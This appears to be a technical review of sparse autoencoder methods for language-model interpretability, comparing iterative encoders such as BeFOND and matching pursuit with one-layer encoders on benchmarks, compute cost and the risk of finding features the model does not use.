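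Another test varied the learning rule. With natural gradients for both inference and learning, BeFOND reached an MCC of 0.500 after 1,000 updates. Two versions that used ordinary gradients for learning, one of which kept natural gradients for inference, were still below 0.500 after 100,000 updates. Settings were tuned separately for each version.

### BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B

For the language-model test, Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 to 524,288 latents on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They first whitened the activations, rescaling them so that every direction had the same variance, and then trained each method on 50 million tokens. They also evaluated the published Gemma Scope autoencoders with their original preprocessing. Those had been trained on 4 billion tokens at the smallest width and 8 billion at the others.

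At 524,288 latents, the results were:

| Method | Training tokens | Probing accuracy, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Matryoshka | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.743 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.773 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

In Chanin's reliability tests, the smallest meaningful difference was 0.004 for both measures, and BeFOND's leads of 0.015 and 0.079 are well above that. On RAVEL, BeFOND was better than BatchTopK at changing the intended attribute (0.800 against 0.719) and at leaving others unchanged (0.854 against 0.776). This is the strongest evidence so far that an iterative method can improve a language-model dictionary, because RAVEL measures the effect of interventions on the model.

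The probing result is less general. At 16,384 latents, BeFOND's probing lead was only 0.003, within the noise, although its RAVEL lead was already 0.055. With five latents per probe, the methods differed little. On AUC, which measures how well one latent's values rank positive examples above negative ones, BeFOND did not lead at 16,384, 65,536 or 131,072 latents. This may be because its latents are nearly binary, so their values carry little information for ranking.

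BeFOND's probing score kept rising with width, from 0.771 to 0.789, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka gained about 0.006 each. This fits the learning rule's purpose, since a wider dictionary has more room for rare features. But Gemma's rare features are unknown, so nobody has measured how well the extra latents match them.

Vafaii and colleagues emphasise that BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's probing score after about 6 million tokens, more than 1,000 times fewer than Gemma Scope used. This comparison overstates BeFOND's contribution to the reduction, because BatchTopK, trained on the same whitened activations for 50 million tokens, also came close to Gemma Scope on both measures. On these tests, a one-layer autoencoder seems to gain little from billions of extra tokens.

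### Inference or the learning rule?

In ablations on synthetic data, BeFOND learned a poor dictionary when superposition was strong and suppression between latents was removed. Removing the preconditioned learning rule made it learn slowly, even with good inference. It is hard to tell how large this slowdown would be in ordinary autoencoders, because they are trained with Adam and the ablation used plain gradients.

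The mean-field baseline comes closer to separating the two. It also has on-or-off latents and infers them iteratively, but its dictionary is trained with Adam. On the full-width synthetic data, it scored far higher than the plain BatchTopK autoencoder, with an MCC of 0.784. On Gemma, with 524,288 latents, it did worse than BatchTopK and Matryoshka on both main measures, so iterative inference alone was not enough to beat a one-layer encoder on a language model.

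That suggests the learning rule is responsible, but the baseline may have been weak. Its probing score fell from 0.761 to 0.751 as the dictionary grew, and its RAVEL score varied much more between seeds than the other methods' scores did. Its inference also differs in detail from BeFOND's. If the baseline was poorly tuned, its results are weak evidence of what a good version of iterative inference would achieve with Adam.

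When Vafaii and colleagues evaluated trained BeFOND dictionaries with one to 40 inference steps, probing accuracy peaked within the first few steps, while RAVEL scores generally improved with more. Most of the benefit for finding concepts therefore seems to come from the dictionary or the first steps. Interventions appear to depend more on accurate codes.

Two experiments on Gemma would settle much of the question. One would keep BeFOND's inference and train the dictionary with Adam, and the other would keep a one-layer encoder and precondition the dictionary updates. Vafaii and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Dario Picozzi that does something similar to the second experiment for TopK autoencoders, but did not include it in their comparison.

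### K-SVD as an independent comparison

The main studies of joint training share some authors. David Klindt worked on both DL-FISTA and BeFOND, and Chanin, who helped develop SynthSAEBench, also worked on BeFOND. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparison from a different group. They adapted K-SVD to process data in batches, so that it can handle millions of activations with thousands of dimensions, and asked whether a more sophisticated algorithm could find better dictionaries than an autoencoder does.

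They trained it on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and evaluated it on six SAEBench measures. They describe the results as competitive with established sparse autoencoders and report similar findings for two DINOv2 vision models. A method with no learned encoder can therefore produce useful dictionaries at this scale, but unlike BeFOND on RAVEL, it did not clearly outperform autoencoders.

If the encoder's errors were the main obstacle to learning a good dictionary, replacing it with per-sample inference and exact atom updates should have brought a larger gain. Standard autoencoders may already find dictionaries about as good as those K-SVD can find on these models. The benchmark may also have missed a real improvement, since many SAEBench measures cannot distinguish similar autoencoders. The result suggests that alternating between codes and atoms does not by itself explain BeFOND's advantage.

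## The cost of iterative encoders

K-SVD, BeFOND, ISTA and matching pursuit all find the code for each activation iteratively. The amount of computation depends on the number of latents, the number of steps, and whether the dictionary is still changing.

### Counting operations

If each multiplication or addition counts as one operation, a dot product of two vectors with d entries takes d multiplications and d − 1 additions, so a one-layer encoder with m latents takes (2d − 1)m operations, or about 2dm. *Generalized Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2011) gives the same count for the search in one greedy step, because the search compares the residual with every atom. Plain matching pursuit with T steps therefore takes about T times as many operations as a one-layer encoder.

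An ISTA step takes about 4dm operations, half for the reconstruction Dz and half for the atoms' dot products with the residual. Skipping the zeros in z would cut the reconstruction to 2dk operations, where k is the number of active latents, but GPUs often run the full multiplication faster. A LISTA layer with a dense learned matrix S takes 2m² operations.

The table applies these formulas to Gemma-2-2B, with d = 2,304 and m = 32,768. The MLP figures are for an encoder with a quarter as many hidden units as latents.

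| Encoder | Formula | Operations per activation |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2dm | 151 million |
| MLP with H = 8,192 hidden units | 2dH + 2Hm | 575 million |
| ISTA, one step | 4dm | 302 million |
| LISTA, one layer with dense S | 2m² | 2.1 billion |
| Matching pursuit, 85 steps | 2dmT | 12.8 billion |
| FISTA, 100 steps | 4dmT | 30.2 billion |

A language model's forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Gemma-2-2B has about 2.6 billion parameters, so it needs about 5.2 billion operations per token. A one-layer encoder adds 3% to that. Eighty-five steps of matching pursuit take about 2.5 times as many operations as the forward pass to encode the activation at one layer.

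At this width, one dense LISTA layer takes seven times as much compute as an ISTA step. Coupled LISTA has no matrix S, so each of its layers takes only 4dm operations.

In orthogonal matching pursuit, refitting the coefficients after each of 85 picks adds only about 50 million operations, or 0.4%, by the formula in *Generalized Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*. The refits slow down a GPU mainly because they are small and have to run one after another.

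An encoder that uses more operations does not always perform better. In the conference version of their paper, O'Neill and colleagues used GPT-2 Small to compare an MLP that had 8,448 hidden units with a locally competitive algorithm that ran for 100 steps. By the formulas above, the MLP needs about 0.3 billion operations per activation and the iterative method about 5.2 billion. The MLP reconstructed better, though with more active latents, and its median interpretability score was 0.83, against about 0.6 for the iterative method. O'Neill and colleagues think poor training probably explains the iterative method's low score.

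### Storing the atoms' inner products

Matching pursuit can avoid most of this work when the dictionary is fixed. After it picks atom j with coefficient c, every other atom's dot product with the residual changes in a predictable way:

dᵢ · (r − c·dⱼ) = dᵢ · r − c(dᵢ · dⱼ).

If a table already holds dᵢ · dⱼ for every pair of atoms, the update takes one multiplication and one subtraction per atom, about 2m operations in total, and the encoder never has to calculate the residual. In the three-atom example, x = 0.5d₁ + d₂ has dot products of 1.207, 1.354 and 0.707 with the atoms. Matching pursuit picks d₂, whose dot product with each of the other atoms is 0.707, so it subtracts 1.354 × 0.707 from the other two values. The new dot products are 0.25, 0 and −0.25, as before.

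For Gemma-2-2B, each step now takes about 66,000 operations instead of 151 million. The encoder still compares the activation with every atom once at the start, so 85 steps take 157 million operations in total. This is only 4% more than a one-layer encoder and 82 times fewer than the plain version. The speedup would be less than 82-fold, because each step fetches a new row of the table from memory and does very little arithmetic with it.

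The same method works for orthogonal matching pursuit, where it is known as Batch-OMP. *Modern GPR Target Recognition Methods* (2022) derives the update, which uses only the table and the initial dot products. *Signal Classification under structure sparsity constraints* (2018) gives an operation count from Rubinstein and colleagues. In the notation used here, it is

2dm + k²m + 3km + k³

per activation, plus dm² once for the table. With 85 active latents, this comes to about 397 million operations per activation, 2.6 times the cost of a one-layer encoder.

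The drawback is that the table takes a lot of memory. It has m² entries for m latents. With 32,768 latents, that is 1.07 billion entries, or 2.1 GB at 16 bits each. With 524,288 latents, the largest width in the BeFOND experiments, the table would take 550 GB. *Matching Pursuit LASSO Part II* (2013) rules out stored tables for very large dictionaries for this reason, but treats the computation needed to build one as negligible when many signals share it.

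During training, the table goes out of date whenever the dictionary changes. Recomputing it takes 2dm² operations, or about 4.9 trillion, as much as encoding 32,768 activations with one layer. Even so, for a batch of 4,096 activations, computing a fresh table and running 85 steps that use it would take about a ninth as many operations as running 85 steps without it. Backpropagation complicates this, since the gradient has to reach the dictionary. One solution would be to use the table only to choose atoms, then recalculate the coefficients from the chosen atoms. *Learned Greedy Method (LGM)* (2020), which unrolls orthogonal matching pursuit into a network, suggests Batch-OMP for evaluation, when derivatives aren't needed.

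An inefficient implementation can waste these savings. According to *A Practical GPU-Accelerated Implementation of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2024), scikit-learn can compute the table in advance but then encodes the signals one at a time in a Python loop, and this loop is the main bottleneck for large batches.

Two other methods reduce the work without a full table. Generalised orthogonal matching pursuit picks several atoms per step. In simulations, picking five at a time took about a third as many steps as picking one at a time. But all five picks use the same dot products, so the method loses some of the protection against interference that distinguishes matching pursuit from TopK. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each atom only a few nonzero entries. An optimised version of orthogonal matching pursuit ran 70 times faster than the ordinary one with seven nonzero entries per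 atom, but only five times faster with 200. The fastest of these CPU versions encoded 224 tokens per second. At that rate, 300 million tokens would take 15 days, so the paper also describes a GPU version that picks atoms in blocks.

### Measured training times

The December 2025 test of MP-SAE on Gemma-2-2B used the plain method, in which each step takes as much computation as a full one-layer encoding. A standard autoencoder took about two hours to train on one Nvidia H100 GPU. MP-SAE with a residual threshold and a cap of 300 or 400 steps took about 24 hours. Without these limits, training could easily take more than 100 hours.

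The version with exactly 85 steps trained more than three times faster than the threshold version, probably because a GPU encodes a whole batch together and continues until the slowest activation is finished. With a cap of 300 steps, a batch in the threshold version can take up to 3.5 times as many steps, even if most of its activations stop much earlier.

These figures imply that the fixed-length run took less than about eight hours, or roughly four times as long as the standard autoencoder, although its encoder did 85 times as much arithmetic. Both runs presumably spent much of their time on work common to both, such as producing the activations. The slow encoder also made two of the SAEBench tests, SCR and TPP, take too long to be practical on MP-SAE.

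Vafaii and colleagues timed BeFOND more carefully, on eight H200 GPUs, with the activations already in memory. The table gives the seconds needed for the first million training tokens:

| Latents | BeFOND | BatchTopK | Mean-field with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 33.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 65,536 | 119.0 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| 131,072 | 234.7 | 17.9 | 19.9 |
| 524,288 | 989.3 | 70.1 | 78.3 |

BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK. It ran a random number of inference steps, about 16 on average, and had to solve linear equations to update its dictionary.

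The mean-field baseline ran 20 inference steps and was almost as fast as BatchTopK, so iteration alone doesn't explain why BeFOND is slow. But the baseline used a different software framework. At the largest width, its inference works out to about 150 trillion operations per second on each GPU, more than an H200 can do in full 32-bit arithmetic, so it probably used a faster, less precise mode. A better implementation might therefore speed up BeFOND considerably.

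### Does needing less data make up for it?

At the measured speeds for 524,288 latents, BeFOND would take about 1 hour and 40 minutes to train on the 6 million tokens it needed to match Gemma Scope's probing score. BatchTopK would take six and a half days to train on the 8 billion tokens that Gemma Scope used. If Gemma Scope's autoencoders train about as fast as BatchTopK, BeFOND reaches the same score more than 90 times faster, even though it takes longer per token.

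On the same data, BatchTopK reached about the same probing score as BeFOND within 50 million tokens, which would take 58 minutes. BeFOND needs less data but more time to reach that score. The reason to use BeFOND is that it achieved other results that BatchTopK did not, especially on RAVEL, but training it on the full 50 million tokens would take nearly 14 hours.

Needing fewer tokens matters more when the studied model is large. A model with 405 billion parameters needs about 810 billion operations for each token's forward pass, so collecting activations can take more compute than training the dictionary. However, the figure of 6 million tokens excludes the 500 million that Vafaii and colleagues used to calculate the statistics for whitening the activations. A smaller sample might have been enough.

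### Cheaper compromises

A one-layer encoder can make a first guess, and a few corrective steps then improve it. With five ISTA steps, this takes 22dm operations, or 1.7 billion in the Gemma example. Sun and colleagues' semi-amortized method used this approach on language models. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (Fujita, 2026) measured the trade-off between speed and quality on small images. Its model has two levels of sparse codes, and the second describes the first.

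On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the results for different divisions of the work were:

| Learned stages | Corrective steps | Test loss | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.499 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.457 | 0.246 |
| 1 | 7 | 5.449 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.474 | 0.129 |

One learned stage alone took about 0.03 milliseconds, while 100 steps of ISTA took several milliseconds. Most of the improvement came from the first few corrective steps. Adding learned stages instead of corrective steps was faster but less reliable, and without any corrective steps it sometimes made the results worse. Fujita trained a separate dictionary for each setting, so the gains don't come from inference alone.

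These results may not carry over to language models. The first dictionary had 256 atoms for images of 784 pixels, so it had fewer atoms than dimensions and avoided the kind of superposition that makes inference hard. The times are also for single images on one CPU thread.

Leave-one-out refinement, which has results only on SynthSAEBench, takes much less compute than an ISTA step because it rechecks only the active latents. It takes about 4dk operations, which is less than 1 million for 85 active latents, or 0.5% of what the one-layer encoder uses.

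Another possibility is distillation. Researchers would train the dictionary with iterative inference, then train a one-layer encoder to predict the resulting codes, so only training would be slow. The supervised LISTA experiments did something similar with several layers, but distilling into a one-layer encoder is still only a proposal in interpretability. Logistic regression also uses one layer and scores high on SynthSAEBench, which is a reason for optimism. The distilled encoder would still make mistakes on some combinations of features, and it would copy any errors in the iterative codes.

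One could also iterate only on activations that the one-layer encoder reconstructs badly. If 10% of activations needed 20 ISTA steps each, the encoder would average about 755 million operations per activation, compared with 6.2 billion if all of them did. This would save time only if the program collected the difficult activations into new batches. MP-SAE's residual threshold varied the number of steps but saved no time, because each batch still ran until its slowest member finished. Fujita mentions adaptive budgets only as future work. Reconstruction error would also miss some badly encoded activations, since a code can reconstruct an activation perfectly with the wrong atoms.

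### Training, labelling and monitoring

The extra computation is hardest to avoid in training. The encoder has to process hundreds of millions of activations, backpropagation adds more computation, and any stored table needs constant updating. Researchers also have to repeat the training to compare settings and random seeds.

Labelling latents requires running the encoder over a large collection of text to find examples on which each latent fires. For a billion tokens, 85 plain steps of matching pursuit would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, while running Gemma-2-2B itself would take 5.2 × 10¹⁸. The dictionary no longer changes after training, though, so one table can serve the whole collection. With that table and 32,768 latents, matching pursuit adds about 3% to the operations needed to run the model.

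Live monitoring has the tightest limit because the encoder must keep up with the model as it produces each token. Monitoring all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B with plain matching pursuit would take 64 times as many operations as running the model. A stored table reduces the arithmetic but would need 2.1 GB per layer, and the matching pursuit steps would still have to run in sequence.

A monitor may also need only a few latents, such as ten associated with deception. A JumpReLU encoder can calculate those ten without calculating the rest, which takes about 46,000 operations. An iterative encoder can't do this, because the value of each latent depends on which others are active. For this use, even matching pursuit with a stored table takes more than 3,000 times as many operations as a one-layer encoder.

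## Whether a strong encoder finds features the model does not use

Bricken and colleagues worried in 2023 that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features from an activation that the language model itself cannot access. After trying several classic dictionary-learning methods, they chose a one-layer encoder, partly for this reason and partly because it needed little enough compute to train on 8 billion activations.

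They argue that a neural network can't be finding the sparsest code exactly, because that problem is NP-hard. A one-layer encoder looks much like the MLP layers inside a transformer, so they expect it to be about as good as the model at recovering features from superposition.

Suppose a latent tracks whether a text is sarcastic, but no later layer uses that information. A researcher who assumed that the model uses every feature the encoder finds would wrongly conclude that sarcasm affects the model's answers.

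Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The model reads features from an activation with one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity.
2. A feature that no such reader can recover plays no part in the model's computation.
3. A stronger encoder will find features of this kind.
4. A one-layer encoder will not.

### How a model reads its activations

A single neuron in an MLP layer works as the first premise describes. It computes ReLU(w · x + b), or the same expression with a smoother function in place of ReLU. But the layer has many neurons, and a second matrix combines their outputs.

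The three atoms in the plane show how much this adds. No single ReLU row can compute the middle latent, but two neurons and an output weight can:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₂ = 1.414(h₁ − h₂)

When the input is a·d₂, h₁ is 0.707a and h₂ is zero, so z₂ is a. For a·d₁, both neurons equal a and cancel, and for a·d₃, both are zero. One MLP layer can therefore pass on a feature that a one-layer encoder cannot recover.

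Most transformers also rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. If only one feature is active, this removes the feature's strength a. A single neuron with w = d₂ and a threshold of 0.707 then always detects the middle feature. Many sparse autoencoders encode the activation without this rescaling, which makes the same task harder.

The NP-hardness argument is weaker than it looks, because practical iterative encoders do not solve the exact problem either. Matching pursuit picks features greedily, and ISTA minimises a convex penalty. A few LISTA steps are network layers, so a deep model could do something similar for a handful of important features.

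The model could not do this for a whole dictionary, because a large iterative encoder can use more computation on one activation than the model uses in its entire forward pass, as the operation counts for Gemma-2-2B showed.

### Using a feature without recovering it

An example that Bricken and colleagues give for another purpose suggests that a model can use a feature without recovering it, contrary to what the second premise assumes. Suppose exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, is present at a time, and each determines the next token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off.

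The average loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires only on A and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires on both A and B, so training favors the mixed neuron. The presence of A then changes the model's prediction, although nothing in the model separates A from B.

Adding a direction d, scaled by c, to an activation changes the input of a neuron with weights w by c(w · d). A direction therefore has an immediate effect on a layer's inputs unless it is perpendicular to all the weights applied to the activation. A noisy reading of a feature can also improve predictions if it is usually right, so exact recovery is too strict a test of whether the model uses a feature.

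Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a weighted sum of their directions, and linearly accessible if a linear map can recover them from the activation. Under superposition, features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider this a reason to use nonlinear inference, while Bricken and colleagues consider it a reason for caution, since nonlinear inference might recover something the model cannot.

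The activation alone cannot show whether the model uses a particular feature, because that depends on the weights of later layers. Training does little to encourage features that no later layer uses, but some unused information probably remains. For example, an activation may still contain details of the input token that earlier layers used and later layers do not.

### What a linear decoder rules out

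A strong encoder can compute many properties of an activation, but the linear decoder limits which of them are useful as latents. Suppose a model has one direction for French text and a perpendicular one for computer code, each with strength 1 when that kind of text is present. An MLP encoder could easily compute whether exactly one of the two is present.

A latent for that property would need one atom that reduces the error for both French and code. The best such atom points halfway between the French and code directions and removes only half of the squared error in each case, while separate latents would remove all of it. Training on reconstruction therefore discourages the artificial property, even though the encoder could compute it.

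Probes, which are classifiers trained with labels, lack this protection. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that a representation contains a linguistic property or only that the probe has learned the task. They introduced control tasks, in which each word type has a random label, so a probe can do well only by memorising the labels. They argued for probes that do well on the real task and badly on the control, and linear probes tended to meet this standard better than MLPs.

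The worry about strong encoders is similar, but sparse autoencoders train without labels, so their encoders aren't trained to detect a particular property. The third premise is still partly right, because a strong encoder may find any feature that has its own direction and helps reconstruct the activation, whether or not the model uses it.

### One-layer encoders have the same problem

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a one-layer autoencoder is also trained only to reconstruct the activation, and its loss does not measure effects on later layers. A direction that accounts for a lot of variance will get a latent even if the model does not use it. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their latents could in theory reflect structure in the training data that is irrelevant to the network's function.

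In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the one-layer encoder was arguably stronger than the part of the model that uses the same activations. The autoencoders decomposed the outputs of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. After those neurons, the model has only linear maps, a normalisation step and the final softmax, so a latent's effect on the output scores is approximately linear. The encoder is more like an MLP layer, with a separate threshold for every latent, and the largest autoencoder had 131,072 latents.

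A one-layer encoder can also miss features that the model does use, as the two-neuron calculation shows. Restricting the encoder therefore replaces one kind of mistake with another, and the argument from architecture does not establish which is more common.

Some researchers may need the strong encoder only to learn the dictionary. They can then discard it and use the atoms for steering, or train a simpler encoder to detect them. How the strong encoder decides when a latent fires then matters less, but it still matters somewhat because codes that activate the wrong latents also train the wrong atoms.

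### Three kinds of error

The objection covers only unused features. These are present in the activation, and the code correctly includes them, but later layers do not use them. A strong encoder can make two other mistakes that look similar to someone reading the latents.

One possible error is a false detection, where a latent fires although its feature is absent. In the three-atom example, the sparsest code for x = (1, 1) is 1.414d₂, even if the network had features 1 and 3 active.

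The restricted isometry property would rule this out, but the three atoms don't have that property when two latents can be active, because d₁ − 1.414d₂ + d₃ = 0.

Choosing the sparsest code relies on an assumption about which features occur together. Suppose an activation can be explained either by feature 2 alone or by features 1 and 3 together, and the feature strengths each explanation requires are equally likely. If each feature appears independently in 1% of activations, feature 2 alone is 99 times as probable as features 1 and 3 together. But if features 1 and 3 always occur together, in 1% of activations, the two explanations are equally probable. Per-sample inference with a standard sparsity penalty doesn't account for which features occur together, so it selects feature 2 in both cases.

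Exact coincidences like this should be rare among unrelated atoms in thousands of dimensions, but a near coincidence is enough when the encoder's reconstruction can have some error.

The remaining mistake is that the encoder decides when a latent fires by a rule the model does not compute. An MLP can switch between codes that reconstruct an activation equally well. If the example had a fourth, perpendicular direction for French text, an MLP could encode the (1, 1) part as d₂ in French texts and as d₁ + d₃ in all others. Latent 2 would then seem to detect something specific to French, even if the model treats the two cases alike.

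In matching pursuit and ISTA, the dictionary and a few settings determine the code, which limits how arbitrary the firing rules can be. For example, matching pursuit always picks d₂ for (1, 1), whatever the language. These methods are more prone to false detections, because they activate whichever atom fits best. An MLP has free weights, so it can learn arbitrary firing rules and also make false detections.

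### Matching pursuit on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could measure false detections because SynthSAEBench records which features are present in each activation. They compared matching pursuit with four one-layer designs: ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. All had 4,096 latents, and each was trained at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per setting. The matching pursuit encoder ran for a fixed number of steps.

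Matching pursuit explained the most variance but scored poorly on MCC and F1, the reverse of the Matryoshka autoencoder. The pattern held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed how strongly features were correlated, how often they fired and how deep the hierarchy was.

They then varied the amount of superposition by lowering the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, keeping the 16,384 features and fixing L0 at 25. In the standard version with 768 dimensions, a typical feature has an overlap of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Overlaps between random directions scale with 1/√d, so this rises to about 0.26 in 256 dimensions.

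As overlap increased, the one-layer autoencoders explained less variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit exploits superposition noise, the accidental overlaps between features, to improve reconstruction without learning the true features. They suggest that this may be why simple linear encoders are so hard to outperform in practice.

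A rough calculation shows how this could happen. After the first few steps, the residual contains errors in the coefficients and contributions from features that have no atom of their own. There are at least 12,288 such features, since the dictionary has only 4,096 atoms. If the residual points in a random direction, the best of 4,096 random atoms accounts for about 5% of its squared length in 256 dimensions and less than 1% in 1,536 dimensions. At each step, matching pursuit picks the atom that most reduces the residual, even if that atom's feature is absent.

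The fixed number of steps probably makes this worse. The number of active features varies between activations, but the encoder always takes 25 steps. On an activation with only ten active features, many of the later steps can do little except fit the remaining reconstruction error.

This is evidence of false detections, not of the problem Bricken and colleagues warned about. SynthSAEBench can't test for that problem because it has no later layers that could use or ignore a feature. Its features are also easy to detect with a one-layer method. With 768 dimensions, logistic regression had an average precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968 on the 4,096 most frequent features. So matching pursuit did badly at detecting features that a simpler method could find, rather than finding ones that a simpler method would miss.

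### Where iterative inference improved recovery

Vafaii and colleagues repeated the superposition experiment, also with 4,096 latents, and got a more favorable result for matching pursuit. The table gives the average MCC over three seeds:

| Encoder | 1,536 dimensions | 768 dimensions | 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
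| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ReLU | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Matching pursuit's MCC fell as overlap increased, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found, but the drop was small. At 256 dimensions, matching pursuit learned clearly better atoms than any of the one-layer encoders. The two experiments differ; for example, Vafaii and colleagues turned off a setting that makes a specific feature stronger when its parent feature is stronger.

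This weakens the explanation that matching pursuit improves its reconstruction instead of learning features. Matching pursuit may exploit accidental overlaps and still learn a better dictionary than encoders that cannot correct for interference. The table reports results only for atoms, though, so the codes may still contain many false detections.

BeFOND is also iterative, but it learned better atoms than any of these encoders, so iteration alone can't explain matching pursuit's problems. Three differences between the methods seem relevant.

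BeFOND's latents are either on or off, which makes it harder to fit small leftovers. Let ℓ be the length of an atom, and s the dot product of its unit direction with the residual. Switching the latent on changes the squared error by

ℓ² − 2ℓs,

which is negative only if s is greater than ℓ/2. In the main SynthSAEBench experiment, a soft constraint kept atoms near a length of 3.5, so switching on a latent helps only if s is above 1.75. The prior raises this threshold for rare features. Matching pursuit accepts any positive dot product, because it can choose a coefficient as small as it likes.

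The benchmark suits this design because its features have average strengths between 4 and 5, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.5, so most features that are present easily pass the threshold. In a language model, a feature's strength may vary much more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that F1 fell for every design they tested when strengths varied widely, because weak features became hard to distinguish from interference.

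BeFOND can also switch a latent off again when others explain the same evidence, while matching pursuit never removes an atom once it has been selected. BeFOND has no fixed number of active latents, so it does not have to use extra atoms for a simple activation.

Matching pursuit also learned better atoms when the dictionary was wide enough to have one latent for each true feature. A wider dictionary leaves fewer features without an atom, so there is less in the residual for wrong atoms to fit. FISTA likewise needed a good dictionary in the experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. Strong inference seems most likely to produce false detections when the dictionary is wrong or incomplete, as it normally is for a language model.

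### Intervening on an atom

The most direct test of whether a real model uses a feature is to change an activation along the feature's atom and see how the output changes. Bricken and colleagues did this for a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly.

To remove the latent, they ran the model up to the MLP layer, subtracted the latent's contribution at every token, and ran the rest of the model. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued the text. For the latents they tested this way, the generated text matched the latents' interpretations. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, so its loss did not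 reward sensible effects on the model's output.

An intervention can show that a direction affects the model without showing that the latent's feature was present. Suppose again that features 1 and 3 are active, x is (1, 1), and the encoder returns d₂ at strength 1.414. Removing latent 2 subtracts 1.414d₂, which deletes both active features. The output may change a lot, which would seem to confirm feature 2 even though it was absent.

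Side effects can expose this error. If features 1 and 3 control different things, moving along d₂ will change both. RAVEL's isolation score checks for this, so BeFOND's lead there is better evidence than a large effect alone. Vafaii and colleagues also point out that Sun and colleagues got generally higher intervention scores on Pythia-160M with ISTA codes than with the ordinary encoder's codes for the same dictionary, which suggests that more accurate inference helped.

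Another check compares when a latent fires with how it affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from the texts on which it fired, then use the description to predict which output tokens the latent would make more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. A latent whose firing rule exists only in the encoder should score lower on this test, because the model's response to the atom would not follow that rule.

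A more specific test, using the French example, could remove the same amount of d₂ from French activations, where latent 2 fires, and from similar activations in other languages, where it does not. If the effects are the same, the model probably does not make the distinction that the latent suggests.

### Comparing the model's loss

Replacing an activation with its reconstruction tests all the latents together. In the 4,096-latent autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to reducing the loss, and with 131,072 latents it preserved 94.5%. They warn against taking these percentages too literally, because a long tail of rare features may account for the rest.

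If one encoder's reconstructions explain more variance than another's but the model predicts no better with them, the model probably isn't using the extra detail. But gradient pursuit in DeepMind's experiment and matching pursuit in Vompa's test on Qwen3-4B both preserved the model's predictions better than one-layer encoders did. So the model uses at least some of the extra detail that strong encoders capture.

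However, the loss depends only on the reconstruction, so codes that produce the same reconstruction, such as d₁ + d₃ and 1.414d₂, have the same loss. An encoder could choose the wrong latents for every activation and still have zero loss.

### Training on random networks

A network with random weights has not learned to compute anything useful. If an autoencoder finds features in it that are as convincing as those from a trained network, the random network's features must come from the input text, the network's structure or the autoencoder itself.

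Bricken and colleagues made such a network by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their trained transformer, which kept the distribution of weights the same. Their one-layer autoencoder found many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or code, and the researchers could not find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

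This may be compatible with *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, where Heap and colleagues found similar automated interpretability scores for trained and random networks. A latent for a single token is easy to describe, so it can score well without reflecting anything the network has learned. Bricken and colleagues based their conclusion on the more complicated latents, which they judged by reading examples.

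These controls help calibrate a score. Suppose a strong encoder's latents score 0.80 on a trained network and 0.78 on a random one, while a one-layer encoder's latents score 0.75 and 0.60. The strong encoder scores higher on the trained network, but the one-layer encoder's score depends more on what the network learned. Bricken and colleagues' control used only a one-layer encoder, so it doesn't show how a strong encoder would compare.

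The control cannot identify individual unused features, because a trained network may carry information that a random network lacks and still not use it at the layer being studied.

### Reproducing the code with one layer

The original objection is that a strong encoder finds features that a one-layer reader cannot recover. One could test this directly by running the strong encoder on many activations and recording when each latent fires. For each latent, one would then train a separate logistic regression to predict from the activation whether that latent fires, and measure its F1 on new text.

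If the F1 is high, a classifier about as simple as a single neuron can recover the latent, so the objection doesn't apply to that latent. For a rough comparison, logistic regression reached 0.974 on the true features in SynthSAEBench. The new text should include unusual combinations of features, because otherwise the classifier might succeed only by learning which features normally occur together.

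A low F1 may mean that the latent represents a feature that the model reads with several neurons, like the middle atom in the two-neuron example. The latent may also have many false detections or follow a rule that only the encoder computes. Repeating the test with a small MLP, about as wide as the model's own layers, would help identify the first case. If the MLP succeeds, the model could in principle read the feature within one layer.

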